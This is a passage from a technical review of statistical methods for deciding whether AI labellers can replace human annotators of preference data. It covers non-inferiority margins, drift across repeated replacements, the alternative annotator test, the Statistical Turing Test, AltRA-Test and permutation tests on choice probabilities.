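A non-inferiority test uses only t₁ and can show that the new source isn't worse by more than the margin. In the example, the study with 400 pairs fails this test and the one with 1,600 passes. Drug trials usually allow a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which means comparing the lower end of the 95% interval with the margin. For the study with 1,600 pairs, the lower end is −4.9 points, so it would still pass, but only just.

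Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *AltRA-Test* that non-inferiority tests suit most decisions about replacing annotators. Researchers usually need one label per item, so the relevant target is the judgement that annotators share. AI labels are cheap enough to justify a small loss, and an AI labeller would fail an equivalence test if it raised agreement by being more reliable than a typical person. The paper treats studies of annotator disagreement as a separate case.

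Preference labels for training don't belong entirely to either side of that division, because the reward model also learns from how much the labels disagree. An AI labeller that always returns the majority answer would pass a non-inferiority test, even though its labels can lead to a different ranking, as the example of responses a, b and c showed. A non-inferiority result can show that an AI labeller is a competent annotator, but not that it can replace the annotator pool without changing the trained model.

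A careless study can also produce a pass. *Through the looking glass* explains that a superiority trial will probably fail if it can't distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one, but a non-inferiority trial with the same flaw may succeed. The European Medicines Agency therefore suggests adding a placebo group where ethics allow. A study of preference labels could similarly include a deliberately bad labeller, such as one that chooses at random. If people agree on 66% of pairs, random choices fall 16 points short and should fail clearly. If people agree on only 54%, random choices fall 4 points short, which is within the 5-point margin, so a large enough study would pass them.

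Non-inferiority trials also become easier to pass when participants take the other group's treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants do this, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Something similar would happen if hired annotators secretly asked a chatbot for their answers, because the "human" labels would then be partly AI labels.

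### Average and individual equivalence

The usual standard for generic drugs is average bioequivalence, which compares the mean amounts that two versions deliver across patients. Two versions could meet it even if half the patients absorb much more of the new one and half much less. In the 1990s, statisticians debated a stricter standard, individual bioequivalence, which concerns whether a particular patient could switch versions with no change in benefit or safety. Similarly, two sources of preference labels can each choose the longer response on half of all pairs and still make opposite choices on every pair.

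Radiologists face a closely related question when they want to replace one type of scan with another and have no independent way to establish the right diagnosis. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, compared four studies of whether a shorter MRI protocol could replace the standard one for the spine. All four concluded that it could, but they supported the conclusion in different ways:

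- One found no significant difference in the number of abnormalities. Its pooled counts could hide differences between patients, and it had little power to detect small but important differences.
- Another reported agreement between the protocols, with kappas as low as 0.39. It did not report how often a reader agreed with their own earlier reading, so the low values might reflect inconsistent readers.
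- A third measured the new protocol's accuracy against the old one, which is misleading because the two often make the same errors and the old one isn't always right.
- The remaining study tested for interchangeability, the method that Omoumi and Obuchowski recommend.

The interchangeability test compares two rates of agreement. In *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) measured how often two readers agreed when both used the standard protocol, and subtracted how often they agreed when one used the simplified protocol. The difference is the individual equivalence index. They estimated its uncertainty by resampling patients 1,000 times, and accounted for each patient contributing several vertebrae. For preference labels, the index is human-human agreement minus AI-human agreement. It was 2 points in the worked example.

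High agreement doesn't guarantee a low index. In *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (2014), a semi-automated measurement of the aortic valve agreed with the manual one 87.6% of the time, but using the two interchangeably would have raised the frequency of disagreement by between 1.7% and 12.2%. A researcher with a 5-point margin could not have accepted the semi-automated method on that evidence.

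A related statistic takes a ratio. Barnhart, Haber and colleagues introduced the coefficient of individual agreement in 2007, and *Assessing observer agreement in studies involving replicated binary observations* (2007) adapted it to two-way choices, the case closest to preference labels. Gao (2010), in *Assessing Observer Agreement for Categorical Observations*, gives two versions. With H, M and C again standing for human-human, AI-AI and AI-human agreement, they are

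with people as the reference: (1 − H) / (1 − C);

with neither source as the reference: [(1 − H) + (1 − M)] / [2(1 − C)].

Both versions divide disagreement within a source by disagreement between sources, so the result is 1 if switching sources adds no disagreement. The second version requires repeated labels from both sources. If the labels are independent, it equals 1 only if the two sources have the same choice probabilities on every pair.

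The table shows these measures for the earlier example in which 70% of people prefer the same response in every pair, so H is 58%.

| Replacement | C | M | Individual equivalence index | Coefficient, people as reference | Coefficient, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another pool with the same choice probabilities | 58% | 58% | 0 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed answers, popular on 70% of pairs | 58% | 100% | 0 points | 1.00 | 0.50 |
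| Always the popular answer | 70% | 100% | −12 points | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | +8 points | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The labeller with fixed answers passes both measures that ignore M, so the interchangeability test, despite its name, doesn't establish equal choice probabilities. The test works better in radiology, where a person still reads the new scan and is about as inconsistent as other readers. An AI labeller can be far more consistent than a person. In the worked example, if the AI labeller repeated its answer 95% of the time, its choice probabilities would typically differ from people's by about 41 percentage points, even though its agreement passed the equivalence test.

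Random choice, by contrast, scores well on the ratios because people disagree so often themselves. Parker, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, cite 0.8 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement, which allows up to 25% more disagreement between sources than within them. Random choice passes at that threshold in both versions. Parker and colleagues advise first checking that the disagreement within a source is acceptable. When they compared two devices for measuring breathing rate, repeated readings from the same device could differ by about 9 breaths a minute, when ideally the difference would be less than 5. The coefficient was only 0.68, even though such large differences within a device make the threshold easier to reach.

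These problems are a good reason to report H, M and C separately, with intervals, as well as any index that combines them. An average can also hide a concentrated loss. A 2-point loss overall could be a 20-point loss on the tenth of pairs that concern medicine and none elsewhere. Omoumi and Obuchowski similarly argue that a new scanning protocol has to supply every kind of information that doctors get from the old one. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each important type of prompt, with enough pairs for each.

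### Choosing the margin

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone with the 400-pair interval of −6.9 to +2.9 could choose a margin of 7 and declare the two sources equivalent. Schuirmann insisted that experts in medicine and drug formulation, not the statistician, should set the limits, because the margin is a judgement about which differences matter.

Some margins rest only on convention. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.01 as a typical margin for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, using that margin for agreement (1 percentage point) would require about 31,000 pairs for 80% power, even if there were no true difference. There is little reason to collect that many pairs unless a 1-point loss would matter.

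Human variability is a better starting point for setting the margin. If two groups of annotators differ by 3 points, a developer who accepts either group has little reason to object to an AI labeller that differs by 2. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, set their margin from the gap in agreement between two human groups, while Omar and colleagues scale theirs to how much people disagree. Careless or badly instructed annotators produce a wider margin, as with the range in *Judge's Verdict*. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) makes the underlying point that equivalence to a standard means little without good evidence for the standard.

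Drug regulators limit this problem by also comparing the margin with the established drug's benefit over no treatment. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), they consider both the loss that would still preserve part of that benefit, typically at least half, and the largest clinically acceptable loss, then use the smaller of the two as the margin. For preference labels, random choice could serve as the equivalent of no treatment. If people agree on 66% of pairs, they are 16 points above chance, and preserving half of that allows a margin of 8 points. If they agree on 56%, they are only 6 points above chance and the limit is 3 points, so a 5-point margin would allow the replacement to lose 5 of those 6 points.

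A lower price can justify a wider margin only for errors that average out over more labels. Suppose one source picks the better response 70% of the time and a much cheaper source 65% of the time, with independent random errors. About twice as many labels from the cheaper source would identify the better response equally reliably, and at current prices for AI and human labels they would still cost much less. But more labels will not average out one-sided errors like labeller B's, so a developer who relies on the cost argument also needs a test for those, such as McNemar's.

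The most relevant margin would be based on how label differences affect the trained model. A developer could corrupt known shares of the labels, train on each version, and find how much corruption it takes to change the policy's behaviour noticeably. That threshold would depend on the type of corruption, and finding it requires the training runs that a label comparison is meant to avoid. This approach makes most sense for a developer who expects to replace label sources repeatedly while keeping the same training recipe.

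### Drift across repeated replacements

A margin limits the loss from one replacement, but losses can add up when each new source is compared only with the one it replaces. Suppose people agree with one another on 66% of pairs, the first AI labeller agrees with them on 64%, and each later labeller scores 2 points lower than the one before. With large enough samples, every replacement would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The fifth AI labeller would agree with people on only 56% of pairs, 10 points below the human level and 6 above chance.

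Medical statisticians call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, which is updated much faster than drugs are. They allowed a 5-point margin on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. Every update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but each measure lost 1.25 points for every two updates. Under a policy that required comparison only with the last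 approved version, both measures ended well below where they started.

Comparing every update with the original version prevents unlimited decline, but it can approve updates much worse than the version in use. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software had improved, nearly any later version could pass against the original, so this policy performed about as badly as approving everything. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in that simulation. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each update against all previously approved versions, which controlled the decline without greatly reducing the approval of real improvements.

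For preference labels, the most important safeguard is to include people in every comparison. In the chain of AI labellers, the second is 4 points below the human level. With 6,400 pairs, the 90% interval for that difference would run from −5.2 to −2.8, so the labeller would fail against people even though it passes against its predecessor. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) similarly recommends that margins for migraine drugs depend partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. But old human results are safe to reuse only if they still apply, which Julious (2011) calls the constancy assumption in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*. Since training changes the responses, each comparison needs new pairs and human labels for them.

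Fresh pairs also help when a developer tries many prompts or models. If 20 candidates each fall short by exactly the margin, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Retesting the winner on pairs that weren't used to choose it brings its risk of wrongly passing back to 5%.

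## Tests for replacing a human annotator with a language model

Three published procedures use equivalence or non-inferiority tests to decide whether an AI labeller can replace a human annotator. The researcher collects labels from several people on a sample of items, such as response pairs, and adds one AI label per item. If the AI labeller passes the test, it labels the remaining items.

| Test | What the researcher compares | Type of test | Human labels needed |
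|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | The AI labeller and each person, as a match for the other people | Non-inferiority | At least three identified people, each with 30 or more items |
| Statistical Turing Test | A panel's alpha before and after the AI labeller replaces each person | Equivalence | Two separate groups who label the same items |
| AltRA-Test | Alpha before and after an AI label replaces one human label per item | Non-inferiority | At least three labels per item, from anyone |

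### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the AI labeller with one human annotator at a time. The researcher holds out one annotator and checks, on every item, whether that annotator or the AI labeller better matches the remaining annotators. The match is measured by an alignment score, which for categorical labels is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label.

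Suppose Ana prefers the first of two responses, while Ben, Chloe and the AI labeller prefer the second. With Ana held out, the AI labeller matches both Ben and Chloe and Ana matches neither, so the AI labeller does better. With Ben held out, he and the AI labeller both match Chloe but not Ana, so they tie.

For each held-out annotator j, the researcher calculates two advantage probabilities:

ρ_AI = share of items on which the AI labeller does at least as well as annotator j;

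ρ_j = share of items on which annotator j does at least as well as the AI labeller.

Ties count towards both, so they cancel in the difference d = ρ_j − ρ_AI. This difference is the share of items on which the AI labeller does worse, minus the share on which it does better. The null hypothesis is that d is at least ε, a penalty on the human side for the higher cost of human labels. In effect, ε is a non-inferiority margin. The test statistic is

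t = (d − ε) / (s/√n),

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item results, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. A sufficiently negative t rejects the null hypothesis, which counts as a win for the AI labeller.

Running one test per annotator raises the risk of false wins, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

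(i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

With three annotators, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then rejects the null hypothesis for that p-value and for every smaller one. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the AI labeller wins, and the labeller passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose there are three annotators and the penalty is 0.1. Against each annotator, the AI labeller does better on 20% of items, does worse on 22% and ties on 58%. The advantage probabilities are 0.78 for the AI labeller and 0.80 for the person, so d is 0.02.

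| Items | Standard error | t | p-value against each annotator | Winning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.065 | −1.23 | 0.11 | 0 | Fail |
| 200 | 0.046 | −1.74 | 0.04 | 0 | Fail |
| 300 | 0.037 | −2.14 | 0.017 | 1 | Pass |

With 200 items, each p-value is below the usual 0.05 but above 0.027, the highest of the corrected limits. The three comparisons are identical, so the winning rate jumps from 0 to 1 at about 245 items. The AI labeller then counts as beating all three people, even though it did slightly worse than each of them.

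### What the penalty allows

The penalty is easy to interpret when three people each choose between two responses on every pair. If the other two people agree, the held-out person and the AI labeller each score 1 for matching them and 0 otherwise. If the other two split, both score one half. The average of d over the three annotators therefore equals human-human agreement minus AI-human agreement, which is the individual equivalence index from radiology. A penalty of 0.1 allows AI-human agreement to be 10 percentage points lower than human-human agreement.

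Calderon and colleagues suggest a penalty of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most. The choice can decide the result. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 would turn the failure at 100 items into a pass, with a p-value of about 0.003. In their experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every data set when the penalty was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

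A penalty of 0.2 is risky for preference labels, where even experts often disagree. If three experts agree with one another on 60% of pairs, a labeller that flips a coin is only 10 points behind them, and with typical results it would pass the test on about 110 pairs. Calderon and colleagues do advise reporting the agreement between annotators and, if it is low, using a smaller penalty and more items. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a model look good, and ask researchers to describe the annotators and publish their labels.

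Ties can also let a poor labeller pass. In SummEval, a set of summaries rated by experts, 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were the top score of 5. A labeller that always answered 5 would tie on most items and pass. Mistral 7B's ratings were similarly lopsided, and it passed on consistency, even though its ratings across all four aspects of quality had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. The proposed remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Preference labels coded as left or right don't have this problem when the order is random, because neither label dominates.

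Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten data sets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. None passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, which was the only data set of preferences between chatbot answers. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. On MT-Bench, the best model kept failing as the number of items increased, even with the generous expert penalty. However, most MT-Bench items had labels from only two people, so the test usually compared the model and the held-out expert with a single other person. Calderon and colleagues consider the test less reliable in that situation.

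They also proved that a labeller which always returns the majority vote has the highest possible advantage probability, 1, against every annotator. So the kind of labeller that does best on the test can change the reward model's ranking, as in the example of responses a, b and c.

### The Statistical Turing Test

He and colleagues ask whether an AI labeller can join a group of annotators without changing how much the group agrees. Their procedure has five steps:

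1. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people.
2. Replace one person's labels with the AI labeller's and recompute alpha. Repeat this for each person in turn.
3. Repeat both calculations on many bootstrap samples of the items, using the same sample for the human group and all the mixed groups.
4. Set the margin by measuring the difference in alpha between two separate human groups and multiplying it by a chosen fraction, such as 0.5.
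5. Use two one-sided tests to check whether the average alpha of the mixed groups is within that margin of the human group's.

Most existing data can't be used because two groups must have labeled the same items. Of the 11 public data sets that He and colleagues considered, two qualified. They used 100 films from MovieLens, which two groups of 19 people had rated from 1 to 5. They also used 100 political statements checked by the website PolitiFact, which two groups of 43 crowd workers had rated for truthfulness on three levels. GPT-4o mini supplied the AI labels, and random labels served as a control. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

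| Data set | Margin | Alpha, people only | Alpha with GPT-4o mini | Alpha with random labels | p-value, GPT-4o mini | p-value, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.004 | 0.505 |
| PolitiFact | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He et al. conclude that models can replace human annotators more easily on tasks that depend on taste than on tasks that require knowledge. The PolitiFact results are weak support for this, because adding GPT-4o mini changed alpha by only 0.002 and random labels came closer to passing than the model did.

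The margin is a likely reason for the failure. On PolitiFact, it averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across the ten runs, so it was probably close to zero in some of them. More generally, if a margin is based on the difference between two human groups from the same pool, that difference is only sampling noise. Collecting more labels would shrink it towards zero, and eventually even a perfect substitute would fail the test.

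### Large panels and repeated bootstraps

Replacing one person in a large panel barely affects alpha. When i people all label every item, each person is in 2/i of the pairs of labels. If an AI labeller's answers are unrelated to the items, but it uses each label as often as people do, substituting it for one person lowers alpha by 2/i of its original value. The drop is two-thirds in a panel of three, about 11% in a panel of 19 and about 5% in a panel of 43.

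This explains why random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008 on PolitiFact. That drop is less than a quarter of the average margin, so random labels would have passed in a more precise study with the same margin. GPT-4o mini also tended to avoid the extreme labels "true" and "false", which people used more often, and this difference had almost no effect on alpha.

He et al. derived the same relationship between panel size and alpha. For MovieLens, they chose a panel of 19 people, using a rule that finds the size beyond which adding annotators makes little difference. A panel this large makes the result more stable but a bad labeller harder to notice. The test would be more sensitive with a smaller panel, or with a margin that shrinks as the panel grows.

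The published formula also miscalculates the standard error. The standard deviation of the bootstrap alphas, s, is itself an estimate of the standard error of alpha, but the formula multiplies it by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bootstrap alphas, as though each repetition were a new observation. Raising the number of repetitions from 300 to 30,000 would therefore cut the standard error to a tenth without any new labels. On MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of repetitions rose from 50 to 500, which He and colleagues interpret as greater stability.

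It isn't clear how much this affected the published results. The human and mixed panels share nearly all their labels, so their alphas rise and fall together. The formula ignores this correlation, which makes the standard error too large and may offset much of the other mistake. It is safer to compute the difference in alpha within each repetition and check whether the 5th and 95th percentiles of those differences are inside the margin. More repetitions then make the percentiles more precise but don't make the evidence look stronger.

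### AltRA-Test

Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many data sets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for these cases. It needs at least three human labels per item, but the people can differ from item to item. The researcher repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
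3. Make a mixed panel by replacing one of the three with the AI label.
4. Compute alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Add the margin, which is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

The AI labeller passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero. For example, if human alpha is 0.40 and mixed alpha is 0.37 in one repetition, the gap is −0.03, and adding the margin of 0.06 gives a result of +0.03. For panels of k people, the researcher multiplies the margin by 3/k, because a single replacement matters less in a larger panel. When Omar and colleagues compared panels of three and ten, 49 of 55 results were the same.

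The margin allows disagreement within the panel to rise by 10%. In a panel of three, the AI label is in two of the three pairs of labels. If the AI labeller uses each label as often as people do, it can therefore disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other. Where people agree on 66% of response pairs, AI-human agreement could be as low as about 61%. That drop is almost exactly the 5-point margin in the earlier example.

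The bootstrap resamples items but not people. If the same three people label everything, a pass is weak evidence of how the AI labeller would compare with three other people. Researchers can reduce this problem by spreading the labels over many people, which AltRA-Test makes easy.

### Simulations with a known answer

Omar and colleagues checked the test on synthetic data in which every item had a correct label. Simulated people and models gave that label or, at a set noise rate, picked one at random. The researchers varied the noise rate separately for people and models, so they knew whether a model was a better or worse annotator than the people.

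With 200 items, four possible labels and six people per item, better models passed 98% of the time and worse models about 1% of the time. With 100 items, better models still passed 88% of the time. The results were almost the same whether each person labelled one item or all 200. Worse models passed more than 5% of the time in only one condition, where their noise level was 0.5 and the people's was 0.4. They passed in 8% of runs there because the loss of agreement was smaller than the margin.

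AltRA-Test also did better than the alternative annotator test and a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test. When the margins were adjusted so that worse models passed all three tests equally often, better models passed AltRA-Test more often than the other two, especially in small samples. This is probably because AltRA-Test pools all the labels, while the other two tests split them by annotator.

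The simulations are a limited guide to preference labels. Most preference labels have only two values, and at 200 items the pass rate for better models fell from 98% to 82% when there were only two possible labels. The simulations also define a better model as one that gives the correct label more reliably than people do, but there may be no correct label when people disagree because they want different things.

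Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version for researchers who want to preserve human variation, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This version requires far more data. Even after Omar and colleagues widened the margin from 10% to 12.5% of human disagreement, models exactly as noisy as the people passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

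### Results on 20 data sets

Omar and colleagues then ran AltRA-Test on up to 300 items from each of 20 real data sets of text, images, audio and video. They tested 18 models, each on the types of input it could handle, which gave 201 combinations of model and data set. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 combinations, or 35%. In 49 of those, adding the model raised the panel's agreement.

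With the best prompt for each combination, the number of passes rose to 95, or 47%. That figure is probably too high. The researchers chose among up to five prompting methods using the same items they used to count passes, so some of the extra passes may be luck. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, gave 83 passes.

Whether a model passed depended more on the data set than on the model. Every text model passed when guessing the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 data sets. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

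One data set of labelled photographs had independent correct answers, and people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed AltRA-Test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer and people usually know it.

Preferences are much further from that ideal. Five of the 20 data sets record which of two outputs people prefer:

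| Data set | What people compared | Human alpha | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Chatbot responses | 0.28 | 4 |
| T2I-DPO | Generated images | 0.12 | 8 |
| Vibe-Arena | Web page designs | 0.12 | 15 |
| T2V-Preference | Generated videos | 0.04 | 74 to 90 |
| TTS-Preference | Synthetic voices | 0.01 | 15 |

Only MultiPref has a human alpha above 0.2, the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend for using the test. On MultiPref, where people also rated how strong their preference was, the average margin was about 0.07. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, so it agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. Both GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24, a drop smaller than the average margin, so their results depended on how much the drop varied between repetitions. Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, a drop well beyond the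 margin.

### When people barely agree

The minimum human alpha of 0.2 matters because AltRA-Test's margin grows as human agreement falls. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

Larger studies would make the problem worse. Random choice between two responses disagrees with people 50% of the time, and the test allows 15% more disagreement than people have with each other. If people agree on less than about 56.5% of pairs, an alpha of 0.13, random choice is within the margin and would pass in a large enough study. Both T2I-DPO and Vibe-Arena are in this range.

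Omar and colleagues accept that replacing people is harmless in one sense when alpha is near zero, since the human labels are almost random. They advise first obtaining labels on which people agree more. But labels can be useful even when agreement on each pair is low. If 52% of a large population prefers one voice to another, a developer could learn this from thousands of labels. Random labels would not show this preference, but AltRA-Test would probably pass them.

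For preference data, the random control in the study by He and colleagues is therefore worth copying whichever test a researcher uses.

### Do the tests give the same answer?

Omar and colleagues applied both AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test, with a penalty of 0.1, to 94 combinations of model and data set. AltRA-Test passed 44 combinations and the alternative annotator test passed 42, but the two tests gave the same result for only 68. Kappa, which corrects this agreement for chance, is about 0.44.

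The differences were largest on two data sets where human alpha was 0.20. On the irony data set, nine of 11 models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alternative annotator test. On DICES-350, which concerns the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the alternative annotator test. Two models passed the Statistical Turing Test on DICES-350, the only data set with the two groups of people that test needs. Neither data set has an independent answer, so nobody can tell which result is right.

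A researcher could exploit these differences by running several tests and reporting only one that the model passes. Choosing the test and its margin in advance prevents this. The choice should depend on how people supplied the labels and what the developer wants to preserve. The alternative annotator test suits a study in which three experts label every pair, while AltRA-Test suits one in which hundreds of crowd workers label a few pairs each.

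### How recent papers use the tests

Researchers have begun to cite the alternative annotator test as a reason to trust an AI judge. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) study questions that contain a false assumption. They use Gemini 3 Flash to score the answers from 1 to 5 and justify this choice with the test. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5-mini to describe clusters of a language model's internal activity, for example as broad or narrow in theme. They use the same test to check its labels against those of graduate students.

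In both papers, the researchers use the AI labels to measure something they want to report, not as preference labels for training. Passing the test is more persuasive here because written criteria define each label. Even so, an overall pass might not be enough to support the conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that methods that are better at catching false assumptions tend to be worse on ordinary questions. A judge that was too strict on one type of question and too lenient on the other could distort this comparison and still pass a test that pooled both types.

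Calderon and colleagues found differences of this kind within single data sets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed when judging colour but did poorly on shape. They recommend testing each aspect or domain separately and correcting for multiple tests across all of them. Five domains with three annotators each would mean correcting 15 p-values together. Results can also differ between demographic groups. Of the four models that passed AltRA-Test against the whole pool on DICES-350, three failed against at least one group.

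### Errors that all three tests can miss

People and models may make the same mistakes, such as preferring a confident answer that is wrong. Since all three tests use human labels as the standard, a shared mistake counts as agreement. Omar and colleagues simulated this by choosing one wrong label for each item in advance and directing at least half of all errors to it. When people and models shared this tendency, models noisier than people still passed AltRA-Test only 2% of the time. But a model that passes may share people's errors, which the researchers acknowledge their test can't reveal.

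When only the people had the tendency, the pass rate for better models fell to about 90% in all three tests, because a more accurate model agreed with people less. Worse models passed the alternative annotator test 18% of the time and AltRA-Test 2% of the time.

Whether a shared mistake is a problem depends on the purpose of the replacement. A developer who wants the same trained model as before needs an AI labeller that repeats people's mistakes, while one who wants more accurate answers needs a better standard, such as pairs with known answers. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test for researchers who have a single trusted expert. It compares how well the AI labeller and several less qualified people match that expert. The AI labeller passes if, after allowing for the penalty, it does at least as well as half or more of them.

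With left/right coding, the tests also don't distinguish labeller A's random errors from labeller B's bias towards longer responses, so a researcher still needs McNemar's test or a similar test.

The tests also do not use repeated AI labels. With enough pairs, the AI labeller with fixed answers described earlier would pass the alternative annotator test, AltRA-Test, and the equivalence version of AltRA-Test, even though its choice probabilities differ from people's on every pair. Omar and colleagues leave for future work a test that compares the distribution of AI labels on each item with the distribution of human labels.

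## Testing whether two sources have the same choice probabilities

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that directly compares the choice probabilities of two sources. The test needs at least two labels per response pair from each source.

### The test statistic

Two populations compare d items in pairs. Item i beats item j with probability p_ij in one population and q_ij in the other. These probabilities form the d × d matrices P and Q. The null hypothesis is that the two populations have the same choice probabilities on every pair (P = Q). Under the alternative, the root-mean-square difference between the matrices is at least some value ε. The results also hold when the probabilities form a list instead of a matrix, which suits preference data because each prompt usually has its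 own two responses.

Suppose each source gives k labels on a pair, and X labels from one source and Y from the other favour the first response. The pair then contributes

(k/2) · [X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + Y(Y − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2XY/k²]

to the test statistic T. (The published formula also allows different numbers of labels.) The three terms in the brackets estimate p², q² and 2pq, so together they estimate (p − q)². With three labels per source, a pair that splits the sources 3 to 0 contributes 1.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 1.5. If all six labels favour the same response, the pair contributes 1.5 × (1 + 1 − 2) = 0.

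| Labels for the first response, source A | Source B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | −0.17 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | −0.33 |

Two identical sources will sometimes disagree 3 to 0 by chance. Pairs on which both sources' labels are split make negative contributions that offset this, so T averages zero when the choice probabilities are equal. When every pair has k labels from each source, T equals the earlier quantity (H + M)/2 − C, calculated from the same labels and multiplied by k/2 and by the number of pairs.

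A permutation test supplies the p-value:

1. Compute T.
2. For each pair, pool the labels from both sources and deal them back at random, keeping the number per source the same.
3. Recompute T, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which T is at least as large as the original.

There are 20 ways to divide the six labels of the 3-to-0 pair between the two sources, and two of them give a 3-to-0 split. This pair alone would therefore give a p-value of 0.10, and two such pairs would give 0.01.

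The test easily detects the AI labeller with fixed answers, even though it agrees with people exactly as often as people agree with each other. With two labels per source, a pair contributes 1 if each source is unanimous but they disagree, −0.5 if both sources split, and 0 otherwise. This labeller never splits, and two people unanimously contradict it on 21% of pairs, so those pairs contribute 1 and the rest contribute 0. With 30 pairs, the test would reject equality about 97% of the time.

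The shuffle assumes that labels are independent. If each person labels many pairs, a researcher comparing two human pools should keep each person's labels together and shuffle people between the pools, as Rastogi and colleagues did with people's rankings.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Rastogi and colleagues also proved that if each source gives at most one label per pair, no test works without assumptions about the choice probabilities. In their proof, source A flips a fair coin on every pair. Source B either does the same or has a fixed preference on each pair, chosen in advance by a fair coin flip. With only one label per pair, the labels have the same distribution in both cases. A test that wrongly rejects equality 5% of the time when B flips coins will therefore reject it only 5% of the time when B has fixed preferences, even though the choice probabilities then differ by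 50 percentage points on every pair.

Two sources with fixed but unrelated preferences also look like two sources flipping coins, because either way their labels match on about half of the pairs. A second label from each source on the same pairs distinguishes the two cases, because a source with fixed preferences always repeats its first label, while one flipping coins repeats it only half the time.

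A developer with one human label and one AI label per pair can measure how often the two sources match (C), but not how often each would match itself (H and M). If the labels match on 65% of pairs, the sources may be identical and each match itself 65% of the time, or they may be quite different. Only a match rate clearly below 50% would rule out equal choice probabilities, because two draws with the same probability match at least half the time.

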